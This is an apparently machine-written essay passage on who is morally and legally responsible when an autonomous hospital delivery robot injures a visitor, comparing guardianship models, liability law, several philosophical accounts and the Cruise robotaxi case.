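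Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. As Danaher reports, they object that animals are sentient organisms, while robots are machines that do not and will not suffer. They agree that manufacturers should not escape liability, but they think negligence and strict liability are relevant because robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability, not because robots are like pets. An owner trains an animal that already has its own nature, but a manufacturer creates the robot. Even a robot that learns depends on people for its initial design and training. Johnson and Verdicchio add that people fully understand how a robot's electronic circuits work.

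Danaher thinks it matters very little that animals are natural and robots artificial. Robot makers depend on techniques and materials that earlier generations developed, and breeders have shaped domestic animals for generations. He also doubts that anyone has complete knowledge of a modern robot, since teams assemble robots from existing parts and some of the software is too opaque to understand. Also, knowing how something works doesn't make anyone responsible for what it does. Scientists have mapped the genes and neural circuits of the worm *C. elegans*, but Danaher would find it hard to hold them responsible for its behavior.

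The worm isn't a very good test, because the scientists neither designed it nor sent it to work among people. A manufacturer does both, which is a good reason to make robot manufacturers liable for more than dog breeders are. But Johnson and Verdicchio's argument shows much less about the hospital, which didn't design the robot and may understand its code no better than a farmer understands a sheepdog's brain.

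Danaher's most interesting reply is about control. The neuroscientist José Delgado once put electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio controller to stop it from charging at him. Similar implants might prevent many injuries, but Danaher knows of no requirement for the owners of domestic animals to use them. He suggests this is mainly because using them would be cruel, since animals deserve some autonomy. An animal's moral status therefore affects how much control people demand of its owner. Danaher concludes that questions about who is responsible for robots depend partly on whether robots have moral status too.

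He is right that moral status limits how an owner may control an animal, but the law can respect the animal's autonomy and still make the owner pay for the damage it does. The horse's owner may not put electrodes in its brain but still has to pay for the cheese. The hospital could also take many gentler precautions. A speed limit near the lifts is more like a bridle than a brain implant, and it is hard to see how it would wrong even a sentient robot.

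*Probing Networked Agency* (Balogh, 2019) discusses the philosopher John Sullins's example of a guide dog. Sullins suggests that we can think of domesticated dogs as a technology because people have bred and trained them for human purposes. When a guide dog does its job well, people praise both the dog and its trainer. Sullins divides the moral credit among the breeder, the trainer, the designer of the training programme, the user and the dog. A robot that could reason and act on its reasons might then share responsibility too, though Balogh notes that he doesn't endorse the comparison outright.

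Balogh accepts that the dog has a share of responsibility but denies that a robot could, because a dog has instincts that no trainer gave it, while people engineered everything about the robot. She answers the objection about machine learning by saying that a robot learns only within conditions its programmers have set. Her argument does not explain why having natural instincts would make a dog responsible. Humans have shaped wild boars even less than dogs, but nobody would hold a boar responsible for digging up a lawn.

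People can praise a guide dog without expecting it to justify itself when something goes wrong. If it led its user into the path of a bicycle, they would probably look at how the school had trained it and how the user had handled it. Sullins's guide dog example is more useful for what it suggests about the school and the user than about the dog. A blind person relies on the dog to notice dangers he can't see, so it would be unreasonable to blame him for failing to check every step. A nurse who sends a robot to the other end of the building is in much the same position. A rule against negligent supervision can forbid her to send it when its warning light is on, but it can't require her to watch every turn. More of the duty to prevent accidents has to fall on whoever trained the robot and whoever decided where it could work.

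### Masters

Roman slaves were property, but some managed estates, banks and shops for their owners. The law needed rules for the damage slaves did and the debts they ran up, and some modern lawyers have thought similar rules might suit robots.

If a slave stole or damaged something, the owner could either pay the victim or hand over the slave, a practice lawyers call noxal surrender. An owner who knew about the wrong and could have prevented it had to pay in full. If the owner sold the slave before the victim sued, liability passed to the buyer, who then had to pay or hand him over.

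Suppose the delivery robot is worth £8,000 and the visitor's injury costs £12,000. Under a rule of noxal surrender, a blameless hospital would hand over the robot and save £4,000. The visitor might then struggle to sell it. If the robot could suffer, surrender would also be a bad way to care for it, because it would go to a stranger with good reason to resent it.

Pagallo is more interested in the *peculium*, a fund that the head of a household let a slave manage. The fund remained the owner's property, but the owner was usually liable for the slave's business debts only up to its value. This protected owners from ruin and gave people who traded with the slave some confidence that he would pay. Pagallo thinks a robot that makes contracts could have a similar fund. If the hospital's robot had £10,000 for ordering supplies, a linen company could check the balance before agreeing to a large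 order.

A fund like this works less well for accidents. Pagallo recognises that they raise a different problem from contracts. He suggests that the law might limit the owner's liability to the value of the robot's fund plus any compulsory insurance, because he worries that people would otherwise hesitate to use robots. If the fund held £10,000 and the insurance paid up to £50,000, someone whose injury cost £75,000 would have to bear the remaining £15,000. Unlike the linen company, a visitor in a corridor can't refuse to deal with a robot that has too little money. To protect visitors, the law would have to set the insurance much higher than most injuries cost, and then the fund would hardly matter.

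Pagallo expects different comparisons to suit different robots. In some cases, he thinks, an owner's liability may depend on whether the owner could have prevented the harm, as a parent's does. In others it may depend on whether there was a chance event the owner could not have guarded against, as a pet owner's does. He also compares robots with employees, whose employers are liable even when they are not at fault.

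Employers are the modern successors to masters, and older English law books discuss employment under the heading "master and servant". An employer owes its workers wages and a reasonably safe workplace. It also pays for the wrongs they commit in the course of their work, which is called vicarious liability. This is a natural model for the hospital. If a porter carelessly pushed a trolley into the visitor, the hospital would have to pay, and it seems unfair to let it avoid paying by replacing the porter with a machine. Custers and colleagues describe a moral principle that supports the same result, that those who benefit from an activity should bear some responsibility for it. They say this principle may partly explain some existing forms of strict liability.

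The hospital pays for the harm a porter does because the porter did something wrong, but a robot can't be careless in the same sense, since it has no duty to take care. A court could get round this by asking whether a reasonably careful porter would have turned the corner as the robot did, and holding the hospital liable if not. This test might be hard to apply to a robot that avoids most human mistakes but makes some that no porter would make. It would at least give the visitor the same protection from a robot as from a person.

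The comparison with slaves raises a moral problem that the comparison with employees doesn't. Pagallo says he isn't proposing to treat intelligent robots as modern slaves, and he uses Roman law only for its ways of dividing losses. But slaves could manage a bank because they were people, and the law that let their owners profit from this was a grave injustice. If a robot had enough of a mind to be a person, capping its owner's liability wouldn't justify owning it. Lawyers could describe the fund for a robot that was merely a sophisticated machine as a limit on liability, backed by a deposit, without referring to slavery.

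Roman law also gave slaves very little in return for what it took from them. The emperor Antoninus Pius made it an offence for owners to kill their slaves without cause, which suggests that they could do so before. Pagallo thinks people have duties to preserve and improve their robots, based on a theory in which robots are informational objects and damaging them makes the world poorer. He treats these duties as separate from legal responsibility, so he does not make the argument in step 3 that owners have to answer for their robots because they have a duty to look after them.

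### Trustees

Trustees owe much more than masters did. A trustee holds property he must use for someone else's benefit, such as money a grandmother left for a child's education. He must manage it carefully and not favour his own interests. If he gambles the money away, he is liable to the child.

Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* brought trusteeship into the discussion of AI in 1992. In one thought experiment, described in *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, Solum considers what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee. His AI would look after someone else's property, whereas the argument about deployers such as the hospital requires people to look after the machine.

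Trusteeship would be a very demanding model for deployers. A trustee may not profit from the position unless the terms of the trust allow it, but the hospital leases the robot to get work out of it. A hospital that had to run the robot entirely for the robot's benefit might never be able to send it on an errand. A more realistic arrangement would apply trusteeship to only part of the robot's welfare. The supplier and the hospital might each pay £500 a year into a fund for its repairs and retirement, and choose an independent trustee to spend it. That trustee could object if the hospital put off a repair that would spare the robot pain in order to save money.

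But the trustee would not ordinarily have to pay for the visitor's wrist. If the young woman whose education he pays for runs over a cyclist, the cyclist has to sue her, because he isn't liable just because he is her trustee. Trustees can be liable to strangers for the property they hold. If the trust owns a block of flats and a loose balcony falls on someone, the injured person may have a claim against the trustee as the owner of the building. That liability would come from his control of a dangerous object, whether or not he had looked after the young woman's interests.

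Someone who has charge of a robot may both owe it duties and have to answer for the harm it does, because the robot would have interests that count and might also hurt someone. Trusts for pets show how these responsibilities can fall to different people. Many American states allow people to leave money in trust for the care of a dog. One person can manage the money while another keeps the dog, and if the dog bites a postman, he would normally claim against its keeper. The trustee may have to pay close attention to the dog's care without being liable for the bite.

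Custers and colleagues propose fiduciary duties, like those of trustees, as a way to fill gaps in liability for AI. These are duties between people, and they don't depend on whether a robot has interests. They think everyone who develops, deploys or uses a complex technology should consider the other people involved and their vulnerabilities. Someone may have a duty to report a problem without having a duty to solve it. This would suit a nurse who noticed that the robot was taking corners too tightly. She couldn't rewrite its software, but she could tell the hospital, which could tell the supplier. Custers and colleagues also suggest that the law could presume everyone involved to be liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care.

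### Liability without a dependant

Ordinary law already allows claims against people who use equipment carelessly and manufacturers who sell defective products, so the visitor doesn't have to persuade a court that the robot resembles a child, a horse or a slave. American courts have long dealt with aircraft autopilots in this way. Airlines are usually liable for accidents that autopilots cause, partly because their pilots have a duty to monitor the system and take over if it becomes unsafe.

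The European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products with machines like the delivery robot in mind. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules will continue to cover earlier ones. It treats software as a product and makes a manufacturer liable if a defect injures someone, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume one when the injured person has shown that it is likely.

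If the robot turned into the corridor because the supplier had failed to make it slow down near people, the visitor might have a good claim. The supplier couldn't defeat the claim merely by pointing out that the robot had learned the route itself. But if the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, it would not be defective and the visitor would get no compensation under the directive.

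The directive also leaves most of the hospital's own responsibility to national law. A business that only uses a robot isn't liable as its manufacturer, but it could be if it substantially modified the robot without the manufacturer's involvement and put it back into service. Otherwise, the visitor would have to rely on national rules about negligence, unsafe premises or employers' liability for their staff. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against users, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

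*Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* proposes specific duties, such as monitoring the robot, for designers, operators and end-users, with a presumption of negligence against those who fail to carry them out. The hospital might have to keep a log of near misses and send it to the supplier. If it had ignored three near misses in the same corridor, the visitor could show that the hospital was at fault without knowing how the robot's software worked. The hospital would have this duty even if the robot felt nothing, because the duty is meant to protect people in the corridors.

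### The five relationships compared

The table uses the most common rules, which vary between legal systems.

| Guardian | What the guardian owes the dependant | What the guardian answers for | Usual rule | Where the likeness to a robot fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Support, affection and preparation for adult life | Harm the child does, less so as the child grows up | Fault in supervision, or strict liability for young children in some countries | A robot can become more capable without becoming able to answer for itself |
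| Officer | Training, equipment and rest, though the officer may order soldiers into danger | Crimes the officer knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or report | Fault in command | A robot commits no crime, and nobody can put it on trial |
| Animal keeper | Food, shelter and protection from unnecessary suffering | Injuries and damage the animal causes | Strict liability or negligence, depending on the animal and the country | People design robots and can change them with an update |
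| Master | Very little in Roman law; wages and a safe workplace from a modern employer | A slave's wrongs and debts, or an employee's wrongs at work | Surrender or payment, and liability up to the value of the slave's fund; vicarious liability for employers | Slaves and employees are people, and a robot can't be careless as they can |
| Trustee | Loyalty and careful management for the beneficiary's good | The trustee's own mismanagement, but not ordinarily the beneficiary's acts | Breach of trust | Deployers use robots for their own benefit, and the robot itself may injure someone |

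## Whether a duty to look after a robot makes its deployer responsible for its actions

Step 3 of the argument about deployers is that whoever has a duty to care for something that acts by itself is responsible for what it does. But trustees must look after their beneficiaries' interests and usually don't have to answer for what the beneficiaries do. Step 3 seems natural because parents and dog owners must look after the child or dog and often have to answer for its behaviour. We still need a reason to think that a duty to care for a robot makes someone responsible for its actions.

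The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur observed that people call someone responsible for the actions of others when those actions happened under that person's "charge or care". This is very close to step 3, but it describes how people use a word, and "charge" and "care" mean different things. A prison officer has charge of the prisoners, while the prison dentist cares for their teeth. If a prisoner attacks a visitor, people will want an explanation from the officer rather than the dentist.

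### Where the two duties come apart

A nurse owes her patient careful treatment. If he goes home and robs a shop, nobody expects her to apologise to the shopkeeper, even if he could not have walked there without her help. So a duty to care for someone who acts on his own is not enough to make the carer responsible for what he does.

Conversely, a company can be liable for damage caused by something to which it owes no duties. Goetze (2022) points out in *Mind the Gap* that the law sometimes holds people liable without fault for storing hazardous materials or using explosives. A quarry company has duties to a neighbouring farmer but none to the explosives it stores. If they blow up and wreck the farmhouse, the company may have to pay even though it took every precaution.

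Someone who accepts step 3 could reply that neither case is much like a robot. The patient is a competent adult who can answer for the robbery himself, and explosives do not act. Perhaps step 3 should cover only things that act by themselves and cannot answer for what they do. This amendment is fair, but it has trouble with other patients. Suppose a man delirious with fever gets out of bed and hits someone on the ward. The dietitian, the physiotherapist and the night nurse all owe him care, but only the night nurse has to explain why nobody was watching him. The dietitian's duty may be just as serious, but it is a duty to feed him properly, and she had no say over where he went.

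Suppose the hospital has two delivery robots that behave identically. The one on the second floor can feel frustration, and the one on the third floor feels nothing. Each turns into an unfamiliar corridor and breaks a visitor's wrist. If the hospital's responsibility came from its duty to look after the robot, the visitor on the third floor would have no claim, and the hospital would benefit from proof that the robot had no feelings. It would be strange to tell her that nobody is responsible for her injury because the robot could not suffer.

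Step 3 allows for grounds of responsibility other than the duty of care, so the hospital might be responsible for the third-floor robot on one of those grounds. But that ground will almost certainly apply on the second floor too, since the robots do the same work in the same building. The duty of care could then matter only by making the hospital more responsible on the second floor, and it is hard to see why the visitor there should have a stronger claim.

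### Care that includes supervision

The most promising way to repair step 3 is to say that some kinds of care include guidance. Parents who fed and clothed a boy but never taught him not to hit people would not have looked after him properly. A deployer's care might include this kind of guidance too, although a dietitian's doesn't.

The French anthropologist Bruno Latour held a similar view about technology in general. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, he thought people misunderstood *Frankenstein*. In his reading, Dr Frankenstein's sin was abandoning his creature, not making it. Latour thought people should love and raise their technologies like children. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters* adds that, for Latour, Frankenstein should have educated the creature so it could learn how to behave.

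In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature blames his crimes on his misery and loneliness. If he is right, Victor Frankenstein's neglect helped cause the murders, which is part of why Frankenstein should answer for them. Similarly, suppose a hospital robot that dislikes being stuck behind doors learns to rush at them before they close, and one day it runs into a visitor and injures her. If the staff had ignored its frustration for months, their neglect would partly explain her injury.

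In that case the robot's well-being matters to the visitor, but the hospital is responsible for her injury because its neglect led to it. It would be responsible in the same way if it had neglected a worn sensor. Step 3 is supposed to cover a hospital that has treated its robot as well as possible, and Latour's reading of *Frankenstein* doesn't address a creature who killed someone even though his maker brought him up lovingly.

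Guidance can also be good for whoever receives it. A dog that bites people may have to be put down, so training it not to bite is good for the dog. Similarly, if the supplier would wipe the memory of a robot that had hurt someone, the hospital might owe it to the robot to keep it from hurting anyone. But breaking that duty would wrong the robot, and the visitor's complaint is that she has been wronged, so she needs a duty that the hospital owes to her. *Frankenstein’s Problem*, the text of a 2018 address, welcomes attempts to rethink people's control of technology as a matter of care, but also finds care ambivalent. One reason for ambivalence is that a person can be devoted to a machine and give very little thought to the people it might run over.

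Bryson (2015) argues that building a robot is more like writing a novel than having a child, because people can define everything about a robot, including its goals and what it is able to know. Parents shape their children but cannot decide, for example, how many limbs they have. Bryson's claim is too strong for a robot that learns its own routes, because nobody specified its turn into the new corridor. But the factory gave the delivery robot most of what a child gets from its upbringing. If guardians are responsible because they provide guidance, the supplier should be responsible for more than the hospital, although the hospital has the daily duty of care.

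The hospital could also assign the robot's care and its supervision to different people. Suppose a technician charges the robot, repairs it and frees it from jammed doors, while an operator in a control room watches its position and can stop it. The robot heads towards a visitor for ten seconds while the operator reads a newspaper, and it hits the visitor. The operator is responsible for the collision and the technician is not. If the robot felt nothing, the technician's job would be ordinary maintenance, and the operator would be just as much to blame. In the repaired version of step 3, responsibility therefore seems to come entirely from supervision, which the operator owes to the people in the corridors.

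Supervision also explains responsibility in fewer cases than step 3 was meant to cover. If the operator was watching and had no time to press the button, she did her job properly. Anyone who thinks the hospital should still be held responsible needs another reason. Philosophers have proposed several, none of which depends on the robot's welfare.

### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, extend their "blank check" proposal from military robots to robots of every kind. Under this proposal, the person who activates a robot publicly agrees in advance to be answerable for whatever it does.

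They compare volunteering in advance with other ways of finding someone to answer for a robot. A martyr steps forward after the harm, while a scapegoat is someone the community picks afterwards. They call it a framing when the community picks someone beforehand. People could also pretend that the robot cares about punishment and punish it. To show why volunteering in advance is fairer, they imagine that a robot goes on a killing spree and a mob blames you, though you had nothing to do with it. They then change the story so that you switched the robot on after promising the public that you would answer for it, which makes the mob's wish to blame you seem far more justified.

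The hospital's chief executive might sign before the robot made its first delivery. She would then have a strong reason to insist on more testing. Champagne and Tonkens count this deterrence among the main advantages of their proposal. They expect people to consider what a robot is for before vouching for it, since a security robot may be better placed to do harm than one that delivers goods.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener agrees that people can take on responsibility by declaring that they do, but denies that they can take on blame this way, because blame requires fault and a declaration can't create it. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot would never have moved if nobody had vouched for it. They call this an indirect fault and think it is enough for blame, especially when no other kind of fault is available.

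Kiener's argument seems stronger. The robot would also never have moved if an electrician had not wired its charging point, yet the electrician isn't to blame for what it did. The chief executive's signature doesn't make a reasonable decision about linen a bad one. Like an officer who signs for war robots, she takes on a duty to explain and apologise, and the visitor may care more about an explanation and apology than about blame.

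Much also depends on who accepts responsibility. If a hospital makes every nurse tap "I accept responsibility" before sending a robot out, the nurses haven't really volunteered, because they can't do their jobs without tapping it. Someone senior enough to keep the robot switched off needs to accept open-ended responsibility for what it does.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard make a similar proposal about autonomous weapons, which they call a "moral gambit". The people who design, develop and use such a weapon know that it may do something nobody predicted. If they go ahead, they accept responsibility for that too, and hope it never happens. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing about a risk doesn't make anyone responsible for what follows. A tourist who knows that criminals might mug him on holiday isn't responsible if they do.

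A careful driver is a better comparison than the tourist, who risks only his own safety and hasn't agreed to answer for anything. The driver knows that any journey could end with a pedestrian's death, yet most people would not blame her if someone ran out in front of her car. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves rule out the gambit for lethal weapons because it would risk other people's lives. A hospital risks much less, but the people whose wrists could be hurt never agreed to the risk.

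### Moral entanglement

Goetze thinks people can have a duty to take responsibility for something even if they are not to blame for it and did not volunteer. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap. We would expect his parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as someone at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what it means to be a parent.

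He attributes this to what he calls moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. The parents' past choices strongly influence the child's behaviour, even though the child acts independently. Programmers are entangled with a system that learns, because they choose its training data, set the goal it learns to pursue, and decide when it has learned enough. The people who deploy it are entangled too, because they determine the situations it will meet. When the system harms someone, they should do much of what a guilty person should, such as apologise and offer compensation. They may also take some credit when it does good, as parents may when their child behaves well.

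Goetze's examples include parents and pet owners, who have duties of care, but also an employee who apologises for her company's pollution and a citizen who is ashamed of his country's war crimes. Neither the employee nor the citizen has anything like a parent's duty to look after the wrongdoer. If entanglement explains why all these people should respond, we don't need a duty of care to explain why parents answer for their children.

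According to Goetze, the duty is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity, which is why parents usually have to do more than citizens. On this view, an engineer at the hospital's supplier who lives for her work would owe the visitor more than a colleague who wrote half of the same code but thinks of himself mainly as a drummer. Yet the visitor has no reason to accept less from her colleague. The duty would be better based on how much each person's choices shaped the robot's behaviour. The supplier's engineers would then have the strongest duty, followed by the hospital, which seems about right.

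Uncertainty is also a strange basis for duties. If two neighbours can't tell whose tree broke a fence, they have a reason to find out, but that doesn't mean both trees did. Goetze can answer that the limits of a person's agency are often themselves vague, so there may be nothing more to find out. That answer is more plausible for a robot's training than for the fence.

An entangled person can, among other things, offer an explanation. Kropf, in *Should Care Robots Answer*, divides answerability into a subjective part, the actor's reasons and justifications, and an objective part, whether others can understand what happened. The hospital could largely satisfy the objective part by using the robot's log to show the visitor that a parked bed had blocked its usual route. The hospital could also give its own reasons for using the robot, but it couldn't offer a justification on the robot's behalf.

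### Delegation and deputies

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a robot that helps care home residents stand up. Its developers worked with physical therapists to make it safe, and it adjusts its pressure and speed to suit each resident. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is making noise outside. The robot pulls too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

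Porter argues that the people who decided to delegate the task are responsible for such an injury, even though they did not control the robot's final movement and could not have predicted it. She includes the person who delegates the task on the spot and those who designed the robot, set its limits and approved it for this use. In the corridor case, that means the nurse, the supplier and probably the hospital managers who approved the robot.

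This doesn't yet mean that any of them is to blame. Porter first asks whether the harm is attributable to them, which would make it fair to judge them morally for it. She then asks whether they deserve blame. They do if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the purpose of using the robot didn't justify the risk to other people. A hospital that sends a robot past frail patients to get linen to a ward five minutes sooner might therefore be to blame for an injury it could not have foreseen, but probably wouldn't be if the robot were rushing blood to an operating theatre. This is an attractive feature of her account because it judges the hospital for a decision that people there made.

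Her tracing principle is harder to accept. People often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he chose to drink and knew how drinking affects driving. Tom's injury, by contrast, was unforeseen even at the earlier stage. Porter treats delegation as an exception to the usual requirements of control and knowledge, and anyone who believes in responsibility gaps will ask why it should be one. A possible answer is that people who delegate a task want the benefit of decisions they don't make themselves, so they can't disown the bad ones. This is convincing for a collision, which is an ordinary hazard of sending a heavy machine down a corridor, but less so for a freak accident, such as the robot's radio interfering with a new kind of pacemaker.

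MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, compares robots with deputies, arguing that deploying one is ethically much like sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case someone relies on an agent they don't directly control, and he says morality and law already have well-understood ways of dealing with this. No deputy has to be good at everything, because people divide moral work among themselves. By this standard, the delivery robot must be able to get past people safely, but it doesn't have to judge which ward should get the last clean sheets.

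But soldiers, police officers and lawyers can answer for themselves. If a lawyer forges a document without telling her client, the client may lose the case, but he hasn't committed forgery. The deputy keeps some of the responsibility, and when the deputy is a robot, nobody has that share. MacIntosh makes an exception for the limits of robot technology, which affect whether using a robot as a deputy is responsible at all. The hospital therefore has a duty to choose and test its robot carefully. If it has done so, we still can't tell from the comparison with deputies who should answer for the turn into the corridor.

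### Lending a machine the right to act

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that nobody can have the right to act freely in a society unless they can recognise the same right in others and are open to blame or punishment when they violate it. Machines don't meet these conditions, so a delivery robot has no right of its own to travel along a corridor. A user who has that right can lend it to the robot, and the user's duties to other people come with the loan. They think responsibility is settled before the robot starts moving, so a gap in responsibility appears only if people forget that the robot has no right to act on its own.

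The idea comes from a theory of punishment in which everyone's rights depend on their respecting the rights of others. Under this theory, a person who attacks someone gives up some of his own rights, so the state may lock him up. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect that holding users responsible for their machines will make users more careful and indirectly encourage companies to build safer machines.

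This explains rather well why the hospital can't say that the robot was acting on its own account. But the hospital never had a right to knock people over, so it can't have lent the robot that right. If the robot went beyond what the hospital lent it, the hospital's mistake must have been to lend it anything, but the hospital had taken every reasonable precaution. The theory of punishment makes the problem harder, because on that theory people lose their rights by doing wrong, and the account still needs an explanation of what wrong a careful user has done.

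It is also unclear who counts as the user. The nurse sent the robot out, but she was pursuing the hospital's goals, so the hospital is the more natural choice. The hospital can press the supplier for safer robots only if it can tell a safe robot from a dangerous one before signing the lease.

### When nobody is to blame

The philosopher Peter Königs thinks that nobody may be to blame for some harms, but that "we need not be too concerned" about these responsibility gaps when they occur (quoted in Champagne 2025, *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*). He thinks they can plausibly arise only when the harm did not result from carelessness or malice, so a reckless manufacturer or operator is still to blame, however autonomous the machine was.

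Simpson and Müller also think the gap matters less than people suppose. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise them as saying that the benefits of autonomous machines can override worries about responsibility. Simpson and Müller's argument about war robots is more demanding than this summary suggests, because they also ask whether using the robots distributes risk fairly.

Suppose porters with trolleys used to injure six visitors a year, and the robots that replaced them injure two. If the hospital keeps trying to reduce the number, it could reasonably call the two remaining injuries accidents. But if both injured visitors are blind and had relied on hearing the trolleys coming, blind visitors could fairly object that the hospital has made them less safe while making everyone else safer, even though the total is lower.

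Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to writing off harms in this way. They argue that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues is no less to blame for the wrongs he does commit. That is true because he did something wrong. The two sides disagree about whether anyone did wrong when the robot turned the corner, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute.

Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. He thinks that admitting there is a responsibility gap and not minding makes as little sense as saying that a calamity has happened but bothered no one. Champagne adds that if Matthias had called it "the responsibility problem", Königs could not have accepted that it exists while denying that it is a problem.

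This shows less than Champagne thinks. Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that nobody is to blame, as people say of most landslides. Champagne answers that robots differ from natural events because people choose to make them. His better argument is that blame deters carelessness, so people will be less careful if they know they can't be blamed. But on Königs's view, anyone who is careless can still be blamed, and a hospital that has to pay for accidents has a further reason to prevent them.

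Champagne also objects to comparing an autonomous machine with an arrow that a soldier shoots after taking every reasonable precaution. He compares it instead with the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with little cowboys, and asks whether anyone would give the police guns whose bullets might choose their own direction. This is a good reason to worry about the robots he has in mind. But he says that only autonomy resembling free will creates a responsibility gap, and that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. The hospital's delivery robot chooses routes but has nothing like free will, so his argument gives Königs no reason to change his mind about robots like it.

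### The hospital case on each account

The case is hardest when the supplier had warned the hospital about new routes, everyone had taken proper care, and nobody could have predicted that the robot would turn into the corridor.

| Ground of responsibility | Who answers for the broken wrist | For what, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care (step 3) | The hospital, but only if the robot has a well-being | The robot's action, because the hospital must look after the robot |
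| Supervision | Nobody, because everyone supervised properly | Only careless supervision would count |
| Strict liability, as for explosives | The hospital, if the law treats robots in this way | Compensation, because it brought a hazard into the building |
| Blank check | Whoever signed, such as the chief executive | Whatever the robot does, because she promised to answer for it |
| Moral gambit | The designers and managers who knowingly accepted the risk | Unpredicted harm, because they went ahead anyway |
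| Moral entanglement | The supplier's engineers and the hospital | An apology, an explanation and amends, because their choices shaped what the robot did |
| Delegation | The nurse, the supplier and probably the managers | The injury, because they delegated the task; blame only if the delivery didn't justify the risk |
| Deputation | The hospital | Its choice of deputy, which was a careful one |
| Lent rights | The hospital, as the user | The harm to the visitor, because the robot was acting on the hospital's right |
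| No one to blame | Nobody, though the hospital might still have to pay | The injury was an accident |

The accounts disagree more about blame than about what should happen next. Even Königs could accept that the hospital should explain the accident to the visitor, tell her it is sorry and change the robot's routes. The hospital chose to put the robot there, benefits from its work and is well placed to prevent another accident, which seems enough to make it answerable. Blame is harder to justify. Porter's test is probably the best one here, because the hospital could have asked beforehand whether faster linen delivery was worth the risk to visitors. The nurse could hardly have asked that about a single errand, so it would be harsh to blame her.

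### The robotaxi accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

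California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later, saying that the cars were not safe for the public to use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled its fleet to change the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. It also agreed that year to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to news reports.

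The authorities fined Cruise for what its staff had told them or failed to tell them, not for what its car had done. The suspension was partly about the cars, but its purpose was to protect other road users. Cruise compensated the woman through a settlement, so no court decided whether anyone at the company was to blame for the manoeuvre that dragged her.

In an earlier case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Champagne and Tonkens recount that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show at the time. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, but the Cruise taxi had no safety driver whom prosecutors could accuse of failing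 to do so.

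## Robots that might be responsible for themselves

It would have made no sense to prosecute the Cruise taxi itself. But a more advanced robot that understood why it shouldn't hurt people, and did so anyway, might deserve the blame instead of its deployer. This would complicate the argument about deployers, because step 2, the duty of care, is easiest to defend for robots whose minds most resemble a person's, and those robots may not need anyone else to answer for them.

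### Robillard's dilemma

The philosopher Michael Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, replies to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. He finds it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, sets out his alternative in six steps, which run roughly like this:

1. An autonomous weapon either makes genuine decisions or it doesn't.
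2. If it does, it is responsible for those decisions.
3. Anything that bears responsibility also has rights, or at least interests that count.
4. If the weapon doesn't make genuine decisions, responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it, and the weapon has no interests that count.
5. There is no third possibility.
6. So there is no responsibility gap.

Robillard thinks no AI will ever be conscious, so he applies step 4 to every weapon. In his view, a machine's apparent decision is the collective intention of its programmers in physical form. He adds in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office building full of workers carries out a set of procedures. But he says that if a weapon did turn out to be a genuine agent, people might seriously wrong it by switching it off, reprogramming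 it or making it fight their wars.

If Robillard is right, the argument about deployers fails, because no deployer would ever have to both care for a robot for its own sake and take responsibility for everything it did. If the hospital's delivery robot makes genuine decisions, the hospital has to consider the robot's interests, but the robot is responsible for the broken wrist. If it doesn't, people are responsible for the injury, but they owe the robot nothing.

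Robillard's conclusion that there is no responsibility gap is weaker than it sounds, because he accepts that accidents happen in which nobody is responsible for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. He compares them to unforeseeable malfunctions of ordinary weapons. If the supplier, the hospital and the nurse all took proper care, the broken wrist was an accident of this kind. Matthias would call that a responsibility gap, while Robillard would say it is nothing new. Robillard also suggests that strict liability, as in the distribution of medicines, might help people assign responsibility in complicated cases, but it would settle only who has to pay compensation.

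### Patients that are not agents

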